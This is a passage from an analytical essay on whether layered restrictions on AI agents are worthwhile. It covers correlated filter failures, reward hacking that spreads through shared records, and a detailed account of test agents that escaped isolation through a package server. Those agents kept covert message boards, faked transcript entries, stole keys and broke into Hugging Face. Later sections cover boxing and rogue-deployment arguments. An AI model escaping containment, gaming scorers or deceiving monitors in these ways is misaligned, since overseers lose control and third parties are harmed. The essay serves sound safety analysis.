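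Anthropic's prompt injection success rates for Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, don't quite fit this formula. It predicts 9.5% after 100 independent attempts, and adapting should raise that rate. Rounding could explain the difference, because a true rate of 0.055% per attempt would give about 5% over 100 independent attempts. Some of the test scenarios may also be almost immune to attack, so that most attempts against them are wasted. Someone facing a persistent attacker should plan around the figure for 100 attempts.

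Repeated attempts are risky for the agent, though, if a failure can set off an alarm. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure has a 1% chance of alerting somebody who shuts the agent down for good. The chance that the agent ever succeeds is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

however long it is willing to keep trying. Without the alarm, an agent with unlimited tries would almost certainly succeed. The agent can get around both the filter and the alarm, and together they still prevent about nine tenths of the harm, which contradicts the third premise. The calculation does assume that the shutdown is final. An attacker who can start again tomorrow with a new agent gets a fresh 9% chance each time.

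### Eight steps with an alarm on each

The chance of detecting an attack also grows with each step. If an attack takes eight steps, and each has a 20% chance of being noticed, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%. After four steps it is already 59%. Detecting an early step is more useful, because an alarm on the last one may come too late to prevent anything.

This calculation also relies on independence. A monitor that detects every step of one attack in five, and nothing in the other four, also detects 20% of steps on average, but its chance of detecting a given attack is still only 20% after eight steps. Real monitors probably fall somewhere in between. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company discovered the July intrusion by using language models to sort through security data, and that the correlation between several signals exposed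 the attack.

A layer can be useful just by making an attack longer. If the agent has to find a second credential or move to another machine, each step gives somebody another chance to notice, even if the step is easy.

### Three filters that each miss a tenth

Say a company puts three filters in a row, and each misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

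Now suppose that in 2% of cases all three fail together for one shared reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Each filter still misses 10% overall, so in the other 98% of cases it must miss about 8.2%. The share that gets past all three is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 2.05%

That is about twenty times as much as before. Testing each filter separately would not reveal the difference, because each misses 10% in both cases.

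| Number of filters | Attacks that get through if failures are independent | Attacks that get through with a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 2.65% |
| Three | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| Four | 0.01% | 2.00% |

If the filters fail independently, the third stops 90% of the attacks that reach it. With the common cause of failure, the third stops only about 23% of the attacks that reach it, and the fourth stops about 2%. Adding more similar filters can't bring the share of attacks that get past all of them below 2%.

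A worse filter that doesn't share the weakness would help more. If the company adds a filter that misses half of all attacks but fails independently of the first two, the total falls from 2.65% to 1.33%. Similarly, Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that researchers trying to train safe AI systems should often favor a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more dependable one that fails under the same conditions as the rest. After comparing seven techniques, they tentatively conclude that many of the weaknesses are shared.

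In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee pasted in the malicious prompt herself, so her judgment and the model's failed for the same reason. Asking her to approve the upload would probably have added little protection.

To find out whether filters fail together, the company has to test them together. With 500 test attacks, it should expect about ten to get through if the common cause exists, and probably none or one if it doesn't. Such testing becomes impractical when the claimed failure rate is tiny. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

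### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known test of independence concerns ordinary programming. Engineers had hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and taking the majority answer. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

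Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, whereas independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

The shared faults turned up at both universities. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may simply be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They warn that their result comes from one small program and may not extend to others. They also say that it doesn't make redundancy useless, only less reliable than the independent model predicts. (Supporters of the method were not pleased, and *A Reply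 to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing the work.)

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used five coding agents running 23 models and asked for the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

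Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 tests, while three programs voting together failed on 131. More than two thirds of all possible trios never failed. If the failures had been independent, though, the average trio would have failed less than once in a million tests. Because the programs shared faults, voting cut failures by only about two thirds, but that could still be well worth the extra programs.

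### Sagan's case against more guards

Extra protection can even reduce safety. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which warned against simply posting more guards at nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks.

One of Sagan's examples, reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is about aircraft engines. A spare engine keeps the plane flying if another stops. But an engine can also explode or catch fire and destroy the rest, and Sagan assumes 40% of engine failures do this. Suppose each engine fails on 10% of flights, an unrealistically high rate that keeps the arithmetic simple, and the plane can fly on any one engine. A plane with one engine then crashes on 10% of flights, a plane with two on 8.2%, and a plane with three on 11.5%. The third engine increases the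 risk of an explosion or fire by more than it reduces the risk of every engine stopping. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

An insider who works for the attackers is the equivalent of the fire among guards, and hiring more guards makes one more likely. Sagan also worries that guards who know about each other may each leave the work to somebody else, and that people who feel protected may take more risks. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, managers stopped supporting a delay after an official reminded them that a crucial joint had a backup seal, but the cold weather disabled both seals.

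Sagan's critics mostly questioned how large these effects are. In his model of guards leaving work to each other, each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, and a force of six is useless. Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) showed that protection does not collapse if each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. With a multiplier of 0.95, protection rises to almost 100% and stays there as many more guards are added. There was no public data on the real numbers, so Bunn recommended measuring them in mock attacks. Yellman's *Redundancy in Designs* (2006) also argued that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* ran a simulation based on Sagan's assumptions and found that insiders could make extra guards counterproductive and that shirking made this worse, but overconfidence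 alone did not have that effect.

Sagan's argument is best read as a warning that a layer can have a large hidden *k*. Anthropic describes a possible case among agents, in which a second agent reads untrusted web pages and passes only the relevant facts to the main agent. This layer helps unless the main agent trusts the second agent's report more than it would have trusted the page. An attacker who deceives the second agent then has more influence than they would have had without the layer.

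Overconfidence is harder to judge. Anthropic says that a tight boundary lets people relax their oversight, and it provides a container in which Claude Code can run without approvals. Replacing approvals with a container is reasonable if the container prevents more harm than the approvals did. But people repeat the *Challenger* mistake if they also start putting production credentials in the container because it feels safe.

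### Layers built from the same model

Many of the layers proposed for agents are AI models that review code, approve commands or watch for attacks. These models may make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did, and one model's failure may cause others to fail, as in Sagan's example of the engine fire.

There is good evidence that models often make the same mistakes on ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which is a reason to doubt that better models will be better checks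 on each other.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 models for interpreting images were worth fewer than three independent voters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. None of these figures measures how often two models would miss the same malicious command, because exam questions are not attacks. But they are a reason not to multiply the two models' miss rates together without testing the pair.

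In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how failures spread, using a task much like the one in auth.ts. Agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer. An agent could honestly fail that test, report it, or break the instructions and cheat by writing code that recognized the test and returned the wrong answer.

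Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labeled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated.

Suppose a company assumes that at least one of three such agents will refuse to cheat. It would calculate from the solo rate that all three cheat 0.03% of the time. If each has seen an accepted cheat and cheats at the 94% rate, the figure is 83%. The model and its instructions are the same in both cases, so testing the agents one at a time would miss the problem.

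Vaid also tried a reviewer running on the same model as the agents it checked. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so sharing a model did not stop it from catching them. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. In the formula, the reviewer had a high *s*, but the record was raising *n*. That may be tolerable while the reviewer catches nearly everything, but each new cheat is another chance for it to miss one.

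A warning from an honest agent helped if it came before the system accepted the cheat. After reading the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before the code is accepted. Separating the agents also seems to help. Fresh agents working on a new problem with only written notes from an earlier agent cheated 39% of the time if that agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time if it had seen an empty record.

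The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the study can't show how often cheating starts or spreads in real workplaces.

### What restrictions cost

The fourth premise doesn't specify the size of the costs, which varies a lot. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic, and those in the last row come from Hugging Face.

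| Restriction | What it offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A chance to refuse, though users approved about 93% of requests | An interruption every time, and less attention as requests pile up |
| Sandbox | Enforced limits, and 84% fewer requests | Configuration for each new capability |
| Automatic approval by a classifier | Stops about 83% of overeager actions and misses about 17% | Blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands |
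| Virtual machine | Keeps the agent's code away from the host computer | Hides that code from the company's security software |
| Safeguards on commercial models | Refuse requests that look like attacks | Refused requests from Hugging Face's own investigators |

Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks of launching Claude Code. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often, because they had switched from checking every step to watching for trouble. Anthropic expects this kind of monitoring to get harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

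Even though the classifier rarely blocks harmless commands, most of its blocks can be false alarms if overeager commands are rare. Say that 10 of every 10,000 commands are overeager. The classifier would block about 8 of them, along with 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. But the developer would deal with only 48 interruptions, compared with 10,000 if she had to approve every command.

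When isolation hides an agent from security software, *k* should include the lost detection. In the eight-step attack, the software had an 83% chance of noticing something. If all eight steps take place inside a virtual machine that the software can't inspect, that chance falls to zero. The virtual machine may still be worth having, because it can prevent the attack from reaching anything valuable.

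Hugging Face's investigators needed to give a model large numbers of real attack commands. The safety filters on the commercial models they tried couldn't tell the investigators from an attacker and blocked the requests. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and ran it on the company's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the attack logs from going to an outside provider. Hugging Face says that this is not an argument against such safeguards, and advises companies to have a suitable model ready before an incident. With one ready, the filters would have hindered the investigators much less.

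### Two restrictions for the agent fixing auth.ts

Suppose the developer works in a team of 20 who all use coding agents in a sandbox. The agents can currently read the team's cloud keys and connect to the internet. The company is considering two restrictions. The figures that follow are invented.

The first proposal is to remove the keys from the sandbox and let it connect only to a company server that supplies approved software libraries. Without this, the company expects an agent to leak a key about once every five years, at a cost of $500,000. It thinks the change would prevent 90% of these leaks. Setting it up, maintaining it and waiting for missing libraries would cost $25,000 a year. The value is

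0.2 × 0.9 × $500,000 − $25,000 = $65,000 a year

The company should adopt it. The change would pay for itself even if leaks happened only once every 18 years.

The other proposal is to have developers approve every command inside the sandbox, including `npm test`. With the keys gone, the remaining key leaks would cost an average of $10,000 a year. Agents also spoil somebody's project folder about 20 times a year, and restoring it from version control takes $500 worth of work, which adds another $10,000. Approval would prevent perhaps 5% of this $20,000, because `npm test` looks the same whatever the agent has written in auth.ts. If each developer answers 40 requests a day at ten seconds each, the team loses about 511 hours over 230 working days, or $51,000 at $100 an hour. The value is

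0.05 × $20,000 − $51,000 = −$50,000 a year

The company should reject this one. Better reviewers wouldn't rescue it, since even preventing all of the remaining harm would save only $20,000.

Moving the keys out of the sandbox removed most of the harm that the approvals could have prevented. If the keys had stayed, the expected harm would be $110,000 a year, and developers attentive enough to prevent half of it would save $55,000, slightly more than the cost of their time. The approvals might then have been worthwhile.

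The company can still require approval when a command needs to access something outside the sandbox, for example to publish code to the shared server. If the sandbox cuts approval requests by 84%, as Anthropic's did, the cost falls to about $8,000 a year, and developers can give more attention to the requests that remain.

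## A hard case: the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

The company in the last example let its agents connect only to a server that supplies software libraries. OpenAI used much the same setup for its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Its agents got onto the internet through its server and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. This incident supports the futility objection more than any other so far.

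### From an impossible test to a break-in

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must attack a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the limit of its models' abilities, so it ran the agents without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic reviewers that its public products use. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install libraries from an internal OpenAI package server, JFrog's Artifactory, which could fetch material from the internet.

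Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt give the fullest account of what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and received no payment. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

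Many of the agents had tasks that probably could not be done. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from this group. The intrusion then went as follows (times are in UTC):

1. On July 8, shortly after midnight, an agent reached a public website through Artifactory. Later that day, agents that were supposed to work in isolation began leaving each other messages in the names of folders on the server.
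2. On July 9, agents took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. This gave them a more convenient base outside OpenAI.
3. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' keys exposed in a public dataset, and shared them.
4. Early on July 11, agents uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to disclose secret keys. That afternoon they ran their own commands on one of the servers.
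5. By July 12, less than 13 hours after those first commands, they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines.
6. On July 13, Hugging Face cut them off.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own systems on July 19. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about some stolen keys it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. The two companies then realized from this that they might be investigating the same incident.

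Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, including preparations outside Hugging Face. The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face, according to the extract in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. A Hugging Face employee noted that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

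Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how to fool the scorer. The agents had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of starting to exchange messages. However, they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they got each flag. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents could have passed without the intrusion by submitting the flags.

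### The server that OpenAI rebuilt

OpenAI had already removed its agents from Artifactory once. In May, agents in training began using the server to exchange notes and reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI saw an agent doing this. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to the run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

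On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the server, which finally drew a serious response. Responders found an unauthorized account and programs the agents had installed. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route to administrator access, and had a clean replacement running early on July 6. The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

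Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on its first day. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the end of July 8 the agents had internet access and a new message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, by Wijk and colleagues' count, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

These were new runs on a clean server, with no hidden account to let the agents back in. But the server could still fetch material from the internet, agents could still create folders on it, and the test still included tasks with no known solution. OpenAI also reports that the research model had been trained during the period when the earlier message board and internet access existed, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using such channels. Evicting an intruder works only if the defender also closes the way in. Here the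 way in included the tasks the model was given and what it had learned in training, which wiping a server can't undo.

The rebuild delayed the agents' return to administrator access. They tried to regain it on July 9 and failed, and didn't succeed until July 13, when they used a different flaw. That delay would have been valuable if anyone at OpenAI had been watching for a second attempt.

### Which layers were in place

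| Layer | Condition in July | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation around the agents | Present and broken | It refused direct connections, but agents went around it through the package server |
| Shared package server | Present and broken | It gave agents a route to the internet and a place to leave messages |
| Production safeguards: classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review | Absent | OpenAI left them off to measure the models' full ability |
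| Monitors that read the models' reasoning | Absent | OpenAI used them elsewhere, but not on these tests |
| OpenAI's security alerts | Present, with a weak response | An alert in June did not stop the run, and the next one to expose the agents' activity after the rebuild came on July 19 |
| Hugging Face's internal access limits | Present and mostly broken | Stolen keys opened several groups of machines, though some requests for further access failed |
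| Hugging Face's detection | Present and effective, but late | It exposed the attack after the agents had spent a weekend moving between machines |
| Revocation of Hugging Face's keys | Present and effective | Keys that the remaining agents held stopped working |

The first two rows are less independent than they look. The network rules kept agents off the internet except through Artifactory, so they were only as strong as Artifactory, and the separation between agents depended on the same server. The server was therefore a common cause of failure, as in the example of the three filters. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog's release notes for a repaired version list eight separate vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

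Revocation locked out the agents that were still running. Wijk and colleagues describe agents finding that their keys no longer worked, and one of them told the others that a Hugging Face token was now invalid. But the attack was already fading. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same time. The investigators don't know why, but because this happened before the lockout, revocation doesn't explain the whole decline.

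Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week. That suggests the weekend timing helped the agents, although the company doesn't say how long the original warning went unanswered.

### What the agents took and what they left behind

The damage falls into the three kinds set out earlier. It also extended to OpenAI's own systems, partly through a separate series of attacks that ended on July 19.

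| Kind of harm | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Session-bound | Agents ran their own code on 41 production servers | The package server went down on July 4 |
| Portable | Keys to databases, cloud accounts, the messaging system and the private network; contents of five datasets; four private code repositories | The package server's signing key; 956 secrets read from a cloud-hosted secrets management service |
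| Durable | Compromised machines that the company had to rebuild | 22 administrator accounts; a compromised cluster of machines; reusable key material left on the server |

Hugging Face could replace the keys, but it could not take back the data that agents had made public. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms. Other agents encrypted a private archive of test material, split it into five parts and posted them publicly. Outsiders collected material that the agents left in public repositories, and HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 such items.

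According to Hugging Face's timeline, the five stolen datasets appeared to contain cybersecurity challenges and solutions, and the agents accessed no other customer content. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches. Leaked solutions can ruin a benchmark, but they expose far less about people than a stolen customer database would.

Hugging Face also found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or apps, and it verified that its published software packages and container images were clean. Altered software could have spread to everyone who downloaded it. The agents did modify a private code repository and propose a change to it, which triggered an automatic process that ran their code. The proposal was closed without being merged.

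The layers don't deserve all the credit for this. The agents were looking for help with a test, which sabotage would not have provided. They had administrator-level access to several clusters and might have been able to alter more if their goal had required it.

At OpenAI, some of the harm outlasted the runs that caused it. On July 13, agents stole the key that the package server used to sign administrator passes. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found the key material, along with code for forging passes, in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read. They used it to make themselves administrators again. Deleting an account would not have stopped them, because they could forge a new pass.

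The evidence has gaps. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their roughly 1,300 transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. They could not rule out that a few agents ran on other models. They also could not rule out that agents edited the board's messages, because OpenAI copied the archive on July 20, a day after agents gained control of the machines that held it. There was too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. They acknowledge that this model, which had taken part in the attack, might have misled them.

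Their investigation did not cover the extent of the security damage. The finding that Hugging Face's public models and supply chain were clean therefore rests on the company's own checks, and its count of 17,600 actions includes only those it could recover.

### Tests made with hindsight

After the incident, OpenAI tested some of the layers that had been missing. It built an evaluation to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. That rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the standing instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's public products. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records of the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. It estimated that its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before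 the agents breached Hugging Face.

These results are encouraging, and some are easy to believe. The agents often stated in their reasoning that they were doing something wrong, which even a simple monitor should detect. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," before carrying on.

But OpenAI says it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognizing the types of behavior involved. Testing the improved monitors on the same incident shows that they can now recognize this attack. It is weaker evidence that the monitors in place in early July would have caught it, or that today's monitors would catch a different one. OpenAI's report also gives no false-alarm rate, so it isn't clear how many harmless runs would have triggered the same alert.

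The recorded agents weren't trying to get past these monitors, either, but they did try hard to deceive the scorer they imagined. They learned to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the fakes they found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they describe different records. In either case, agents that expected a monitor to read their reasoning might have written it differently.

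A warning also helps only if someone acts on it. In June, responders correctly identified the agents' message board, but the run continued. Paging responders on July 10 would have prevented the breach only if somebody had then stopped the agents, which is presumably why OpenAI has since told responders to pause suspicious activity unless they can quickly show that the alert is false.

OpenAI calls the experiments behind the hundredfold figure preliminary, and a small rate can still produce several attackers when thousands of agents are running. A hundredfold reduction would have left roughly seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those seven might have achieved nothing without hundreds of others sharing their discoveries, but it took only one agent to find the exposed keys.

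OpenAI also could not have switched on every safeguard, because ExploitGym requires models to write attacks, and a classifier that blocks attacks would block the test too. The reasoning monitors can run during a test without interfering with it, so leaving them off is much harder to justify.

### What the case does for the futility objection

The circumvention version of the objection requires a real route around a restriction and an agent that will take it unprompted, and this case had both. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but its agents found previously unknown flaws in it, and when OpenAI closed one route, they found another within days. Relying on the environment's isolation alone would have been a serious mistake.

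The earlier calculation about alarms assumed that shutting down an agent after a failed attempt ended the threat. The agents also weakened that assumption, because their discoveries stayed on the message board after their runs ended. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help the others. Shutting down one agent at a time does little against such a group. The defender has to stop the whole group or remove whatever the agents use to communicate.

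But the case can't prove the objection that further restrictions achieve nothing, because several of the relevant layers were missing. It shows that one set of barriers, with a shared weak point and nobody watching closely, was not enough. It is unknown whether the missing layers would have worked, especially against agents that knew about them.

The existing barriers also slowed the agents down. The agents first reached the internet on July 8 and first got secrets out of Hugging Face's servers on July 11. OpenAI didn't notice what was happening during those three days, but with a working alarm it could have had enough time to stop them. And once Hugging Face rejected its old keys, the agents couldn't use them, even if they could still run code elsewhere.

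Much of the damage depended on ordinary weaknesses. People had left working keys on the internet, and one compromised server gave access to keys for others. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the remedies are still isolation, least privilege and short-lived credentials. That seems right but incomplete, because the July agents tested the isolation far harder than most intruders would, and it failed.

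### Other containment incidents of 2026

In several other incidents disclosed in 2026, the agents didn't have to break out of anything. In Anthropic's three July cases, the layer everyone was counting on, isolation from the internet, was missing by mistake. The cases came from cybersecurity tests run with an outside partner, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the companies had left the test environment connected to the internet, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

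In one case, SecurityBrief US reported, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware. The package sent out the company's credentials, and the model used them to get into more of its infrastructure, so the harm spread beyond the system that had run the package.

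Anthropic found these cases by searching roughly 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. It missed a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organization's system, because the search did not include the batch of transcripts that contained it. Anthropic came across that batch in August while gathering material for METR, according to SecurityWeek.

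Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a more favorable result for isolation. In recent tests using its own sandbox tools, the company found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had exploited configuration mistakes, but none of these exploits compromised systems outside the sandbox.

In October Anthropic disclosed more cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, this time during internal use as well as testing. In most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

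The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open, and the developers' classifiers were switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, although most came from one agent's sustained effort. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox.

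The activity began on July 25 and was discovered on July 28, through a general security alert about unusual outgoing traffic. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The most serious attempt, which involved the invented online identities described earlier, had failed because a human maintainer refused to approve the malicious code. AISI found no real-world harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier was in place that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

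## Whether restrictions keep their value as agents improve

AISI's remark about a more capable agent raises the objection that restrictions that hold today are still futile, because agents will soon get around them as they improve.

### Cotra's "losing battle"

Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion with Wijk and Greenblatt, made a strong case of this kind in September 2026. Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, reports her view that focusing solely on securing test environments is a "losing battle". Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

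1. Agents will be much more capable in six months.
2. If they have the same motives as the July agents, they will try their hardest to find holes in the security around them.
3. Developers won't close every hole before an agent finds it.

Therefore, security alone won't keep the agents contained.

Cotra states the first two steps and leaves the third implicit. There is decent evidence about motives. In Patel's *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), a podcast interview, she describes a biology task that an agent couldn't complete because a tool was missing. That agent also broke out of its environment and cheated, which suggests that impossible tasks can provoke such behavior even when they have nothing to do with hacking. (Her team couldn't test this idea, because OpenAI had shut down the main model involved in July.)

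The third step is less certain, because by Cotra's own forecast better security could change the outcome, at least for a while. She thinks agents may already be able to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies of themselves that run inside an AI company without anyone's knowledge. If they can't yet, she expects they will be able to within six months "unless there's a dramatic improvement in the security posture".

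Cotra also supports hardening tests, and she wants developers to change what training rewards so that agents are less inclined to cheat. Her main proposal is to remove training tasks that reward cheating. Leaving them in and penalizing the agents that get caught teaches agents both to cheat and to avoid detection. Discarding only the detected cheats has a similar effect, because if a monitor catches 90 cheats out of 100, the ten it misses still earn their reward.

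She regards these measures as a minimum, expects many of them to fail with superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), and wants common rules for every company. Her argument therefore supports adding a layer of defense. It would support the futility objection only if changing an agent's motives made the other layers unnecessary. Changing its motives wouldn't do that, because a well-meaning agent can still follow malicious instructions planted in a README, or leak cloud keys because a developer pasted in a stranger's prompt.

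In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observe that the AI safety community has largely treated the summer's incidents as a crisis of alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. They place their own view between that community's and the cybersecurity community's.

### Boxing a superintelligence

The objection that restrictions lose their value as AI becomes more capable is much older than coding agents. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. That conclusion is reasonable for a single layer of defense, and it doesn't imply that the layer is useless.

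A stricter design allows the oracle to answer only yes or no. Twenty such answers carry 20 bits, enough to pick one of about a million messages but far too few to encode a useful program. The same limit would prevent the oracle from fixing auth.ts, an example of the usual trade-off between confinement and usefulness.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that the weak point of any such box is the person guarding it, because "humans are not secure." He thought a mind faster and better than a human's could probably persuade the guard to release it through a text-only channel, however good the hardware. In 2002 he tested a version of this on two people who said they could not imagine being persuaded. He played the AI, they played gatekeepers, and each conversation had to last at least two hours. Both let him out, although he had agreed to pay one $10 and the other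 $20 if he failed.

Yudkowsky has never explained how he did it, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". One baffled reader, quoted in his later post *Shut up and do the impossible*, said he could just type "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages. Yudkowsky then played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

The games are some evidence that confidence in one's own resolve is a poor safeguard. They are weaker evidence about a well-designed box, because the rules Yudkowsky wrote afterward give the gatekeeper sole power over the release and forbid consulting real friends. He chose these rules to match the claim he was disputing, and suggested trying a committee of gatekeepers instead. A company can go further and give the person talking to the agent no power to grant anything dangerous. For example, a developer can't hand over a signing key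 that is locked inside a hardware module, even if the agent has convinced her that she should.

### A theorem about every possible program

The most formal argument against boxing comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. It depends on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a perfect test for harmfulness would be such a procedure:

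1. Suppose there is a checker that always correctly determines whether running a given program on a given input will harm people.
2. Take any program, and write a second program that runs the first one and then, if it ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The second program is harmful exactly when the first one stops.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. So no such checker exists.

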